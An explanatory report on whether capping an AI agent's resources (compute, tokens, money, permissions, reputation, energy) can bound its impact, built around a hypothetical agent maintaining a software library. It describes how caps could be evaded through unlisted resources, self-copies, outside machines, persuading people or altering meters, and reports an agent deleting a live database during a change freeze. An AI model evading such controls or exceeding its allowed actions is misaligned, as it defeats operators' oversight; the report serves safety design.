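# Which quantities count as an AI agent's resources, and whether its influence can be metered

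## What a cap on resources promises and what it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, with little human direction at each one. Almost every current agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and puts out text. Because the model can only produce text, a second program, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

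The model reads the goal and writes a request, for instance to open a file or send an email. The harness executes the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the job is done or the harness stops the run. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, whose behaviour programmers fix beforehand. An agent works out its course of action while it runs, so nobody can inspect a finished plan in advance.

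Each pass through the loop uses resources, even when the agent is only deciding what to do next. Foster mentions computation, information, money, risk and human attention. In the broad sense that matters for safety, a resource is anything an agent can hold or use to bring about more than it otherwise could. A cap is an upper limit on how much of a resource an agent may use or hold.

Many operators cap their agents' resources only to control costs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats an account of an engineering team that deployed four cooperating agents in late 2025. Two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification, and the team noticed eleven days later, when a $47,000 invoice arrived. A spending limit would have ended that run early. In the more ambitious safety proposal, the cap is meant to protect against harm of any kind, whatever the agent is trying to do.

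### Why cap resources instead of specifying goals

It is hard to make an agent safe by giving it a safe goal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out that a very powerful system could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet. A designer can add clauses that forbid this and other harms, but a more powerful system needs more of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. Its designer can penalise broken vases, but the room holds many other things a robot can damage, and listing them all may not be feasible.

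One response is to limit the size of the agent's effects without changing its goal. Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's objective as U = u − μR, where u scores success at the task, R measures how much the world differs from what it would have been if nobody had switched the agent on, and μ sets how heavily that difference counts. R is hard to define because every action changes something. They imagine an AI whose choice of breakfast for one capricious voter tips a close election, and they think this ought to count as a small impact even though the consequences are large. One of their candidate measures tracks millions or billions of variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka. Because R is part of the agent's objective, it protects people only if the designers can get the agent to pursue the objective they wrote.

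Checking behaviour in advance is no easier. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent able to run arbitrary programs, whether it will run one equivalent to a given dangerous program. Finite limits on memory, the size of stored values and running time make the question answerable in principle, provided that an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs, but the check may still be impractical. Suppose the agent's memory holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B, and a checker can only observe how the agent responds to different memory contents. In the worst case the checker needs (B + 1)^L + L − 1 observations, which is more than a trillion for forty yes-or-no entries.

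A resource cap is imposed from outside the agent, and whoever sets it doesn't need to know the agent's goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, argues that any agent with goals needs resources to achieve them, so whoever controls the resources has leverage over the agent, whatever those goals are. This holds even if the agent fears nothing and doesn't care about its own survival. Money and computing time also have units, and somebody usually keeps a record of them already.

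Similar ideas appear elsewhere. Eric Drexler's EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) describes AI systems as services that perform tasks "in bounded time with bounded resources". *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes systems whose effects stay within reliable limits even if the systems scheme against their operators. That proposal limits a system's ability at each skill rather than the resources it has.

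### The chain of reasoning

The argument for a cap is that an agent needs resources to have an impact, so if the operator caps its resources, its impact stays within a bound. A cap-based guarantee is a claim that this holds whatever the agent's goals are. Impact here means how much the agent changes the world, measured on the scale used in the guarantee.

A little notation shows where the weight falls. Let c₁, …, cₙ be the amounts of n resources that the agent has used, and b₁, …, bₙ the caps. Ye and Tan's framework enforces the condition that cᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every resource i. That is a statement about consumption, and it becomes a statement about safety only with the help of a function f that gives the largest impact attainable with given amounts. Then

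impact ≤ f(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ f(b₁, …, bₙ).

The second inequality holds because an agent can always leave a surplus unused, so a larger allowance never lowers the worst case, though it may well lower the likely case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that extra resources can be irrelevant to a task or can improve monitoring and recovery. This is consistent with the chain of inequalities, which concerns only the worst case, but it means a tight cap can cut off an agent's means of checking its own work.

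To limit an agent's impact by capping its resources, we need a complete list of those resources, a meter for each one that never reads too low, and a known relation between resources and impact.

The first inequality fails as soon as the agent can use an unlisted resource, meaning one that is not among the n items. An agent with an open-ended goal has reason to find one, because a cap restricts its means without changing its goal. It might run part of its work on a computer outside the operator's control, or persuade a person to do the work. Franco and Gershenson note that a dangerous program too slow for one machine can still do harm on another. Lists also go out of date, because operators expand an agent's role and some deployments let the agent acquire further help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats the restrictions in force on the first day as incomplete evidence about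 later ones.

A meter is a procedure that reports, while an agent runs, how much of a resource the agent has used or holds. A meter that reads too high makes the agent less useful than it could be, while one that reads too low breaks the guarantee, because the agent can pass the cap without the meter showing it. A late reading has the same effect. Language models process and produce text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and in Ye and Tan's system the harness receives the token count for a call to the model only after the call returns. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it.

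Measuring an agent's resource use correctly doesn't help unless something acts on the measurement. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on spending ceilings for agents, reports that its developers' own software had a limit that the code did not enforce, although everything an operator could inspect looked right. The developers found the defect when they asked which test would fail if they deleted the enforcement. The paper also describes an agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone, but no part of the software enforced it.

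Of the things a cap on resources needs, engineers most often assume the relation between resources and impact. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a proof for systems in which agents delegate work to sub-agents.

The operator gives each resource a number between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do. The system adds up these numbers as an agent acts and blocks any action that would push the total over the agent's ceiling. If an attacker takes over a sub-agent, that sub-agent's scope and remaining budget bound the damage. The proof of this bound takes the numbers as given. If an operator entered 0.1 for a resource that deserves 0.8, every step of the proof would still go through, but the bound would be false. Intuition can be badly wrong about these numbers. For example, pressing a button that cuts the power to a million houses, a case described by Amodei and colleagues, uses almost nothing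 that an operator would think to count.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes the assumed relation explicit. Suppose that each attempt at a task carries a chance e of loss of control and a chance h that the run ends for any reason, loss of control included. If the operator tolerates an overall probability ε of loss of control, and ε is smaller than e/h, the largest permissible number of attempts is

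K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

With illustrative values of 0.1 per cent for e, 5 per cent for h and 1 per cent for ε, the formula permits 13 attempts. If e is really 0.2 per cent, it permits 5. The paper calls the result a bound conditional on the model and "not a guarantee", since the chances may shift when the budget changes.

Practitioners are sometimes more confident. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nested limits, from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment in which the agent's programs run) out to network restrictions and spending caps. It describes one coding agent's sandbox as guaranteeing that damage is bounded. That can be true of damage to files on the machine, but it does not follow that all damage is bounded when the agent also writes to people.

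The rest of this report examines the list of resources, the meters that measure them, and what remains of a guarantee when either fails. How resources relate to impact is a separate problem that even a perfect list and perfect meters would not solve.

### Terms for describing a resource

A stock is an amount held at a moment, such as the petrol in a car's tank at noon, and a flow is an amount used over a period, such as the petrol the engine burns on a trip. A cap on one does not cap the other. A person who spends no more than ten dollars a day can still build up savings. Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot not carry a full bucket of water among delicate electronics, even when it has no plan to pour it. Their concern is the stock of water the robot holds, so a meter on the water it pours would read zero throughout.

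A parking space is a rival resource because one driver's use of it shuts out others, while a recipe is non-rival because any number of cooks can follow it at once without using it up. Most familiar budgets subtract what is used from a total, which suits parking spaces and dollars better than recipes.

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters. For example, a teacher might judge learning by the number of homework pages, and pupils who find this out can fill more pages by writing larger.

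A guarantee based on a cap needs an upper bound on resource use, but many meters give only a lower bound, because they add up the uses that somebody noticed and the true figure can be higher. For example, if a household's receipts for the month add up to 300 dollars, 300 is a lower bound on its spending, since some receipts may be missing. If the household began the month with 900 dollars and neither earned nor borrowed any more, it spent at most 900, which is an upper bound.

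### The running example: an agent that maintains a software library

Suppose a small group of volunteers publishes a software library, which is code that other programmers build into their own programs. The library is open source, so anyone may read and copy it. The volunteers have an agent maintain it for 30 days. The agent fixes bugs, releases new versions, answers users' questions and raises money for the project. It may spend 500 dollars, and the volunteers pay for its tokens separately. They also give it write access to one repository, the online store that holds the library's code and history.

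| What the agent has | Limit | What is simple to count | What that count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 30 days | Days elapsed | Programs it started that keep running afterwards |
| Tokens | A fixed allowance for the term | Tokens on the provider's usage record | Work that other people's AI systems do at its request |
| Money | 500 dollars to spend | Payments out of the account | Free services and gifts in kind |
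| Write access | One repository | Changes to the code | Machines that run the changed code |
| Email account | One address | Messages sent | What the recipients believe or do as a result |
| Forum account | One account | Posts | The standing the account gains among users |

The first three rows look easy to meter because time, tokens and dollars have standard units, and someone other than the agent keeps each record. But the fundraising complicates the money row. If donors send 2,000 dollars to an account the agent can pay from, a 500-dollar cap on spending still holds, but the agent now has access to several times that amount.

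An agent's write access to a software library is easy to record, because the agent either has permission or doesn't, and the repository logs each change. It is hard to measure how much influence that access gives the agent. A one-line change may affect every program that includes the library, and the volunteers who maintain it may not have a full list of those programs.

The two accounts are even harder to meter. A mail server can count messages exactly, but the count is only a proxy for influence, meaning a change in what people believe or do that would not have happened without the agent. One message to the right person may bring in a donation or a volunteer's help, even if a hundred routine replies change nothing. If the agent answers well for three weeks, users may begin to install its releases without reading them. Nobody allocated that trust in the agent's budget, and there is no commonly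 used unit for measuring it.

The agent also receives information. Users may email it about security faults that nobody has repaired yet, and one such report could be worth more to an attacker than the whole 500 dollars, even though it would appear in the email account as a single received message.

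## Drawing up the list: what counts as a resource

The volunteers who publish the software library could begin their list with everything they gave the agent, but that would leave out the security fault that a user reports by email, because nobody allotted it to the agent. To decide what else belongs, the volunteers need a definition of a resource. The definitions in the literature disagree even about which of these ordinary things count: money, a password, a good reputation and spare time (days left in the agent's term with no task assigned).

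### Resources as things useful for almost any goal

The oldest definition of a resource in AI safety comes from a thought experiment about a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro (2008) warned that such a robot would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety unless its designers took special care. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually leads to a better outcome. The chess robot could use more computing power to run its algorithms, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro also expects such systems to gather information by trading, spying or building better sensors.

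Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim. Bostrom's basic resources are time, space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), which mature technology could turn to almost any purpose. He treats information and technology as separate aims, but notes that a resource's value depends on the technology available for using it.

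Money and spare time pass this test easily, and a good reputation probably does too. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on beneficial deals if potential partners can't trust it, though he doesn't count trust among the basic resources.

Omohundro and Bostrom set out to predict what most agents will seek, so things that serve only a few goals hardly matter for their purpose. A password for publishing new versions of a software library is one such thing. It wouldn't help an agent win at chess or calculate digits of pi, but an agent whose goal was to slip code into other people's programs could do far more with it than with 500 dollars. A cap on resources that has to hold whatever the agent's goals are must cover anything that serves even one of them. Omohundro and Bostrom's account supplies good first entries for a list of resources, but it can't show that the list is complete.

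### Resources as things that make actions available

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent allocates its resources among them. The set Rᵢ that it allocates to region i determines the menu of actions Aᵢ(Rᵢ) it can choose from there. An action can use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. A resource in this model is something that can change the menu, so techniques and machines count as well as energy and matter.

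The agent scores the final state of each region, adds the scores and follows a plan with the highest total. The main theorem concerns a region i whose state doesn't affect that total. Let u be the best total the agent can reach elsewhere without additional resources. Suppose that region i offers a plan that yields new resources and loses none at any step, and that these gains would be enough for a strategy elsewhere worth more than u. Then every optimal strategy includes an action that produces new resources in region i. If the state of region i does affect the total, but its score can vary by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds when the strategy elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ.

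The paper's worked example is a universe of cells, each of which contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell to X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside one region of m cells. If there are at least m zeros outside that region at the start, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in the region, or all but one.

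According to the theorem, an agent has a reason to seek a resource missing from the list of capped resources when that resource would let it do better than it otherwise could. The goal "raise as much money as possible" meets this condition in almost any setting, but "fix these ten bugs" may not if the agent can already fix all ten. Even a modest goal gives only limited protection. Bostrom describes an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and then keeps acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32.

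The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, that the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and that the agent itself stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system can maximise in this way, and take the model to show what an approximate maximiser would do if it could work out how. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* groups their result with other attempts to formalise the idea that AI agents are likely to seek power. Whether real agents behave as these theorems predict is still in dispute, but the definition can be used to draw up a list of resources without settling that question. A thing counts as a resource if it makes possible actions that were impossible without it.

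The password now counts as a resource, although it fits the model awkwardly. The model lets the agent allocate each resource to only one region at a time. That works for dollars, but an agent can use the same password on two servers at once, so the model would have to include a separate copy for each. Reputation also counts, because an agent can take some actions, such as getting users to install a release without reading it, only if people trust it. Spare time does not count, because the agent in the model can take as many steps as it likes before halting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest letting the agent act only every hundred steps unless it holds certain resources, which would represent computing power, but they call such repairs ad hoc.

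### Resources as things the agent cannot get for free

Physicists use a stricter definition. Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014), in *A mathematical theory of resources*, begin with a set of free operations, which an agent can perform as often as it likes and in any combination. They write a ⪰ b when some free operation turns a into b. Anything that free operations can produce from nothing is free, and everything else is a non-free resource.

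Their main example comes from quantum physics. Alice and Bob work in separate laboratories, where each can do anything to the particles at hand. They can telephone each other but cannot send each other particles in a quantum state. Under these rules they can never create entanglement, a kind of correlation between distant particles that ordinary messages can't produce, so an entangled pair of particles is a resource. Whether the telephone line is also a resource depends on which operations a theory treats as free. It is free here, but in the theory of quantum communication a single use of any channel is a resource.

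Whether something is a resource therefore depends on what the agent gets for free, and this is true of software agents too. By this definition, the publishing password isn't a resource if it sits in a file the agent may read, but it is one if a volunteer has to approve each use. A good reputation is free to an agent that may post on the forum without limit, at least insofar as good answers reliably earn one. Once the volunteers ration posts, the agent has to use some of its limited supply to earn that reputation. Two deployments of the same agent that differ in these ways need different lists of resources.

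The theory's list of resources excludes free things, meaning those the agent can have as much of as it wants, even though they can be dangerous. Any guarantee therefore has to assume that the agent already has them. For example, if the password is in a readable file, the volunteers must work out the worst case assuming the agent has the password.

Wrongly treating one thing as free can make the whole list of resources useless. Coecke and colleagues describe a theory in which all reversible quantum operations are free, as is discarding part of a system. The theory remains meaningful if states of pure noise are also free. If any other state is added, an agent can approximate every possible process using only what is free, so nothing counts as a resource. Similarly, if the library agent's emails are free and it finds a stranger willing to do whatever it asks, computing power, money and passwords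 could all become free too.

### What a valid measure has to do

This theory also has a test for measures. A measure M, which Coecke and colleagues call a monotone, assigns a number to each holding of resources, and it is valid if

a ⪰ b implies M(a) ≥ M(b).

A valid measure of a resource must never rise when the agent uses only free operations. Suppose the library agent can send email freely (ignoring the few tokens that writing it takes) and uses it to raise 2,000 dollars that it can spend. Its holding rises from 500 to 2,500 dollars through free operations alone, so the number of dollars held is not a valid measure in this deployment. If the volunteers instead send donations to an account the agent can't use, the measure is valid again, provided that the agent has no other free way to get money.

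A measure can be valid and still not establish which of two agents has more resources. For example, one agent might have 500 dollars and no password, while another has the password and no money. If neither can turn what it has into what the other has, the theory doesn't rank them, and two valid measures may put them in opposite orders. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) runs into a similar difficulty. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts how much it helps with prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

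Coecke and colleagues prove that some family of measures always captures the full ordering. Their proof uses one measure for each possible resource i, which equals 1 if the agent can turn its holding into i and 0 if it can't. This family can have as many measures as there are resources, so the proof gives no reason to expect that a few measures would be enough.

How resources combine also matters. Amounts of food add up, so two apples are worth more than one. In the paper's simple model, only the highest level of proficiency counts, so a team with two equally good arithmeticians is no better at arithmetic than a team with one. Money adds up like food, but like proficiency, passwords don't add up, since a second copy gives the agent nothing new. A password is also what Coecke and colleagues call a catalyst, after the substances that make a chemical reaction possible without being consumed.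 In symbols, c is a catalyst if a ⋡ b but a + c ⪰ b + c. For example, a could be finished code, b a published release, and c the password that the agent needs to publish the code and still has afterwards. A budget that subtracts what the agent uses up would therefore not record the password's contribution.

A good reputation can also act as a catalyst, as long as the agent doesn't damage it. Spare time is simpler because no free operation adds a day to a 30-day term. The number of days left is therefore a valid measure, unless the agent can leave a program running after the term ends.

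### Lists that people have proposed

Engineers' lists are narrower than any of these definitions. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan propose six resources: tokens, calls to outside software, iterations of the agent's loop, web searches, seconds of computing time, and external cost in dollars. Their sample contract allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 iterations and 5 dollars. All six are measured as running totals that can only grow during a run, so they are easy to compare with a limit.

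The contract has separate places for elapsed time and for skills, which include tools and areas of knowledge, but none for reputation. It doesn't give skills amounts, only whether the agent may use each one, so an agent hired to analyse data can't call payment software even if that software is within its reach. This is sensible for something like a password, but it doesn't measure how much the agent can do with a skill it is allowed to use.

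*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes a wider "agentic autonomy budget" for coding agents, with three parts. The first covers money and computing, including tokens, tools, automated testing and the number of agents running in parallel. The second covers risk, including expected damage, exposure to attack and how easily people can undo a mistake. The third covers the human attention needed to answer the agent's questions, review its work and deal with incidents. Attention at least has a natural unit, time, and Bhati cites Google's finding that a developer spends about 60 minutes on average getting their own code change through review.

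Bhati presents the scheme as a proposal to test. The operator subtracts weighted amounts for cost, expected loss and attention from each plan's value, then chooses the plan with the highest result. A valuable enough plan can therefore justify more of all three, a trade-off that a strict cap would rule out. Separate security rules still apply.

The risk budget is a problem for a cap-based guarantee, because expected damage is impact rather than a means to it. If the list of resources includes damage, somebody has to estimate it by other means, which makes the argument circular.

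### The power categories of MACHIAVELLI

An older list did include social standing. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a test for AI agents made up of 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses what to do at each turn. The games contain more than half a million scenes, most of them about dealings between people. Pan and colleagues wanted to know whether agents that play for points also seek power, harm others and break ethical rules.

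*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) summarises the scheme, which defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and gives it four sources. These are physical energy, measured in watts; money, which represents economic power; well-being, which covers the agent's influence on how well other characters fare; and social influence, which covers its effects on its own or someone else's social status. A researcher scores an agent by letting it play k times, adding the four amounts for each game and averaging the totals.

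The simple sum involves an unstated choice of exchange rates. Coecke and colleagues give the example of a basket of apples and bananas, where an additive measure amounts to a price for each fruit. Any non-negative prices give a valid measure, so validity alone doesn't determine how many apples a banana is worth, or how many dollars equal a rise in status. Well-being has the same defect as Bhati's risk budget, because a change in how other people fare is an effect of the agent's actions, not something the agent holds.

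Language models labelled the scenes, and Pan and colleagues report that they did it better than human annotators. The benchmark also provides gold-standard labels that combine the judgements of several experts. Agreement with experts is a reasonable check on whether a label fits a scene, but it doesn't show that the four categories are complete, because the experts and the models were both working with categories set in advance.

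Researchers still use the benchmark. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, from November 2025, draws on its power scores and expert labels to test a way of steering agents while they play. The benchmark's approach is limited as a meter for a working agent because it relies on labeling consequences in advance. Annotators could do this for the games, whose authors had written every outcome, but the library's users follow no script, so nobody can label their reactions beforehand.

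### The lists side by side

| Candidate | Omohundro and Bostrom | Ye and Tan | Bhati | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Elapsed time | Yes | As a separate limit | No | No |
| Calls to tools | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passwords and permissions | No | As permitted skills | Only as exposure to attack | No |
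| Information | Yes; Bostrom treats it separately | Only as areas of knowledge | Only as the cost of supplying context | No |
| Operators' attention | No | No | Yes | No |
| Reputation or status | No | No | No | Yes |
| Expected harm or others' well-being (impact, not a resource) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Money is the only candidate that appears on every list. For the library agent, the volunteers should first write down what it can do without limit, then list anything they don't want it to gain through those actions. The list would then include its tokens, the money it holds and the money it spends, the days left in its term, its write access, its two accounts, any password or security report it receives, its standing among users, and the time that volunteers and users give it. Expected harm stays off the list because it is what the guarantee is supposed to limit.

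## Testing whether a quantity can be metered

The volunteers' list now runs from tokens and dollars to the agent's standing among users, and nobody can enforce a cap on an item without metering it. The best-known argument about which quantities can be metered concerns computing power, or compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can use compute to govern AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Their argument concerns governments supervising companies that train large models. An operator supervising one running agent needs a quantity to have some of the same properties, and several others.

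### Why compute is easier to control than other inputs

Training a large model is detectable because it takes a great deal of equipment, usually in one place. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws about 25 megawatts before cooling. A building that needs so much power is hard to hide, although an owner might put it underground. Finding the building doesn't show what its computers are doing.

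Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can disconnect everyone else. It is also rival, since a chip can perform only a limited number of operations a second. An inspector can quantify compute by counting the chips and looking up their speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the number of operations performed to the distance a car has travelled, and operations per second to its speed. The supply chain is concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces.

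Some of these properties belong to the chips themselves. As long as computing needs hardware, people will be able to count that hardware and lock it up, and hardware busy with one task won't be available for another. The concentration of the supply chain is a feature of today's market, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it could change. Detectability depends partly on the chips, because every working chip draws power, but only a large cluster draws enough to stand out. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that developers could spread even a large training run over many small sites.

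Compute is hardest to detect when it is used to run agents. Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy of a trained model needs relatively little compute, so the computers running copies are extremely difficult to find. The volunteers can easily see what their agent computes on their own machine, but if it got access to a rented machine elsewhere, no 25-megawatt building would reveal that.

### Whether the amount of compute tracks what a system can do

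Recent critics mostly accept that compute can be counted, but doubt how much the count shows about danger. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for danger, placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls training compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators rely on compute because it suits the export controls they already know how to enforce, and that they therefore ask what they can count instead of which uses are dangerous.

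Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes a more specific criticism. Inference is the computing a model does when someone uses it, as opposed to the computing that went into training it. Extra inference can make up for a smaller training run, and Ord suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × extra inference.

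Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference. The rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations, even though its training compute is below the European threshold. Ord says that counting inference towards the threshold would mean regulating uses of a model rather than the model itself.

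Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, replies that extra inference brings diminishing returns and eventually stops helping. From benchmark results, he estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. (The token counts he gives for one such comparison, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only 14.) His estimate is almost the same as Ord's, since 1/1.4 is about 0.7. They differ over how far a user can substitute inference for training, and Ord had already named these plateaus as the main limitation. Ruiloba Portilla finds plateaus in every period he examined, but newer models can generally use more tokens before reaching one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes keeping the thresholds and adding unusually heavy inference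 to a model's training total.

Ord's point is less of a problem for a cap on a running agent, because such a cap already limits use. Inference compute is worth capping because, if his rule is right, an agent allowed ten times as much of it performs like one whose model had about five times the training, at least until the gains flatten.

Falling compute requirements are a bigger problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point in response to Ord's concern about lasting inference costs, arguing that the cost of a given capability falls fast. A cap of 1,000 hours on a particular chip may therefore allow an agent to do much more next year than it can now, even though the meter works perfectly.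 This matters little over 30 days if the volunteers keep the same model and software, but they would need to reconsider the cap if they changed either.

Compute also leaves out much of what makes an agent capable. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe gains from tools, the software around a model and restricted assets such as undisclosed security faults. The security report that a user might email to the library agent is one such asset. The paper also cites research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Goemans and colleagues want other forms of governance to complement rules about models, not replace them. For the same reason, a compute cap belongs on the agent's list but can't replace the other items.

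### Further conditions for a running agent

A concentrated supply chain makes exclusion easier, because a buyer refused by one supplier has few others to try. For the operator of one agent, concentration is therefore part of excludability, not a separate requirement. Detectability, excludability and quantifiability still matter, but they aren't enough.

**The operator must be able to attribute use to this agent.** A meter on a shared machine or account shows only the total for everyone using it. If the agent's use is recorded as someone else's, the cap fails. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the cap. For example, every change the library agent submits might trigger automatic tests on the repository host's computers, and the volunteers' meter would miss that work.

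**Amounts must add up across copies and sub-agents.** If an agent with a cap of 100 chip-hours starts nine copies of itself, each with the same cap, the ten of them can use 1,000 chip-hours without any one exceeding its cap. The operator therefore needs a meter for the whole group and a rule for combining its members' use. Cloud companies already record customers' chip-hours for billing, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these records don't combine use across providers. Rahman's scenario is a larger version of the same problem, since each site can stay below a limit that the whole project exceeds.

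**The meter must give its reading while the act can still be stopped.** Let r be the highest rate at which the agent can use a resource, and τ the delay between use and an effective stop. If the operator triggers the stop only when use reaches the cap b, the agent can exceed b by as much as rτ, so the operator has to trigger it at b − rτ. An agent on eight chips with a one-minute delay can overshoot by at most 8/60, or about 0.13 chip-hours, which is easy to allow for. The same delay on a bank account could be disastrous, because one transfer can empty it, so the meter has to check each payment before it goes through. Checking beforehand doesn't work for persuasion, because a volunteer can hold back an email but nobody can measure its effect on the recipient before it is sent.

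**The agent must not be able to alter the reading.** If it can, the guarantee depends on the agent's honesty, which a cap is supposed to make unnecessary. Ansari reports that H100 chips already contain counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control program. A billing record on a computer that the agent can't access is safer. For international treaties, Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, because requiring tamper-proof hardware would be too demanding. An operator could accept the same standard for an agent if signs of tampering stopped the agent immediately, but not if they were only found at an inspection months later.

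### Compute

Accelerators are chips specialised for the calculations that AI models need. The simplest unit for metering them is the accelerator-hour, which is one chip reserved for one hour. An agent with eight chips reserved for 30 days uses 5,760 accelerator-hours, whether or not it keeps them busy. Multiplying the hours by each chip's top speed gives the upper bound on operations that a guarantee requires.

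Counting operations directly would be more precise, because an idle chip uses up hours but performs hardly any operations. But an operator would have to trust the counters. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree about whether rival states could rely on such hardware. Their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

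The volunteers have a much easier task than rival states. They can rent a machine for the agent alone and read its hours from the provider's bill. If the model runs on chips that serve many customers at once, nobody can read the agent's accelerator-hours directly, so counting tokens is the practical substitute.

### Electrical energy

A meter on a machine's power cable measures voltage and current, multiplies them to get power in watts, and adds up the power over time to get energy, usually in kilowatt-hours. An eight-chip machine that draws 10.2 kilowatts all day uses about 245 kilowatt-hours. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a language model, used roughly 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, which is an average of 150 kilowatts.

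Energy readings from separate machines can easily be added together, and software running on a machine can't reach a meter outside it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters that could detect tampering and report their readings remotely. These meters would still show nothing about the machine's calculations. Ansari adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

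Any split of one machine's energy among its users is always an estimate. A computer might draw 4 kilowatts when idle, 7 with either of two agents running alone, and 9 with both. When both are running, the meter measures only the total of 9. The first agent's share could be 2 kilowatts (the saving from stopping it), 4.5 (an equal split) or 7 (what the computer would draw with that agent alone). All three figures are reasonable, because the agents share the idle power and some of the working hardware.

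If a guarantee depends on a cap, the safe choice is to count all 9 kilowatts as the agent's use or to give the agent a separate machine. Counting only the agent's estimated share might be fairer for billing, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the agent's use.

### A robot arm's force, speed and reach

Safety engineers were setting limits on machines near people long before anyone set them on software agents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its standard for industrial robots in February 2025. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) explains the new Class I, for weak robots. The arm's moving parts may weigh at most 10 kilograms, its tool point may move at most 250 millimetres a second, and it may exert at most 50 newtons of force, about the weight of 5 kilograms.

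A Class I robot has to meet these limits at its maximum capability, without relying on safety functions. An agent that took over the arm's software couldn't make it push harder than its construction allows. To check the force, the manufacturer measures how hard the arm can clamp downwards and sideways. Fifty newtons on half a square centimetre is a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. According to Ferraro and colleagues, research at the University of Mainz found that both the force and the pressure are below the onset of pain for every part of the body it covered. They also note that the standard gives the smallest contact area as half a square centimetre in one place and one square centimetre in another. The larger area would halve the pressure.

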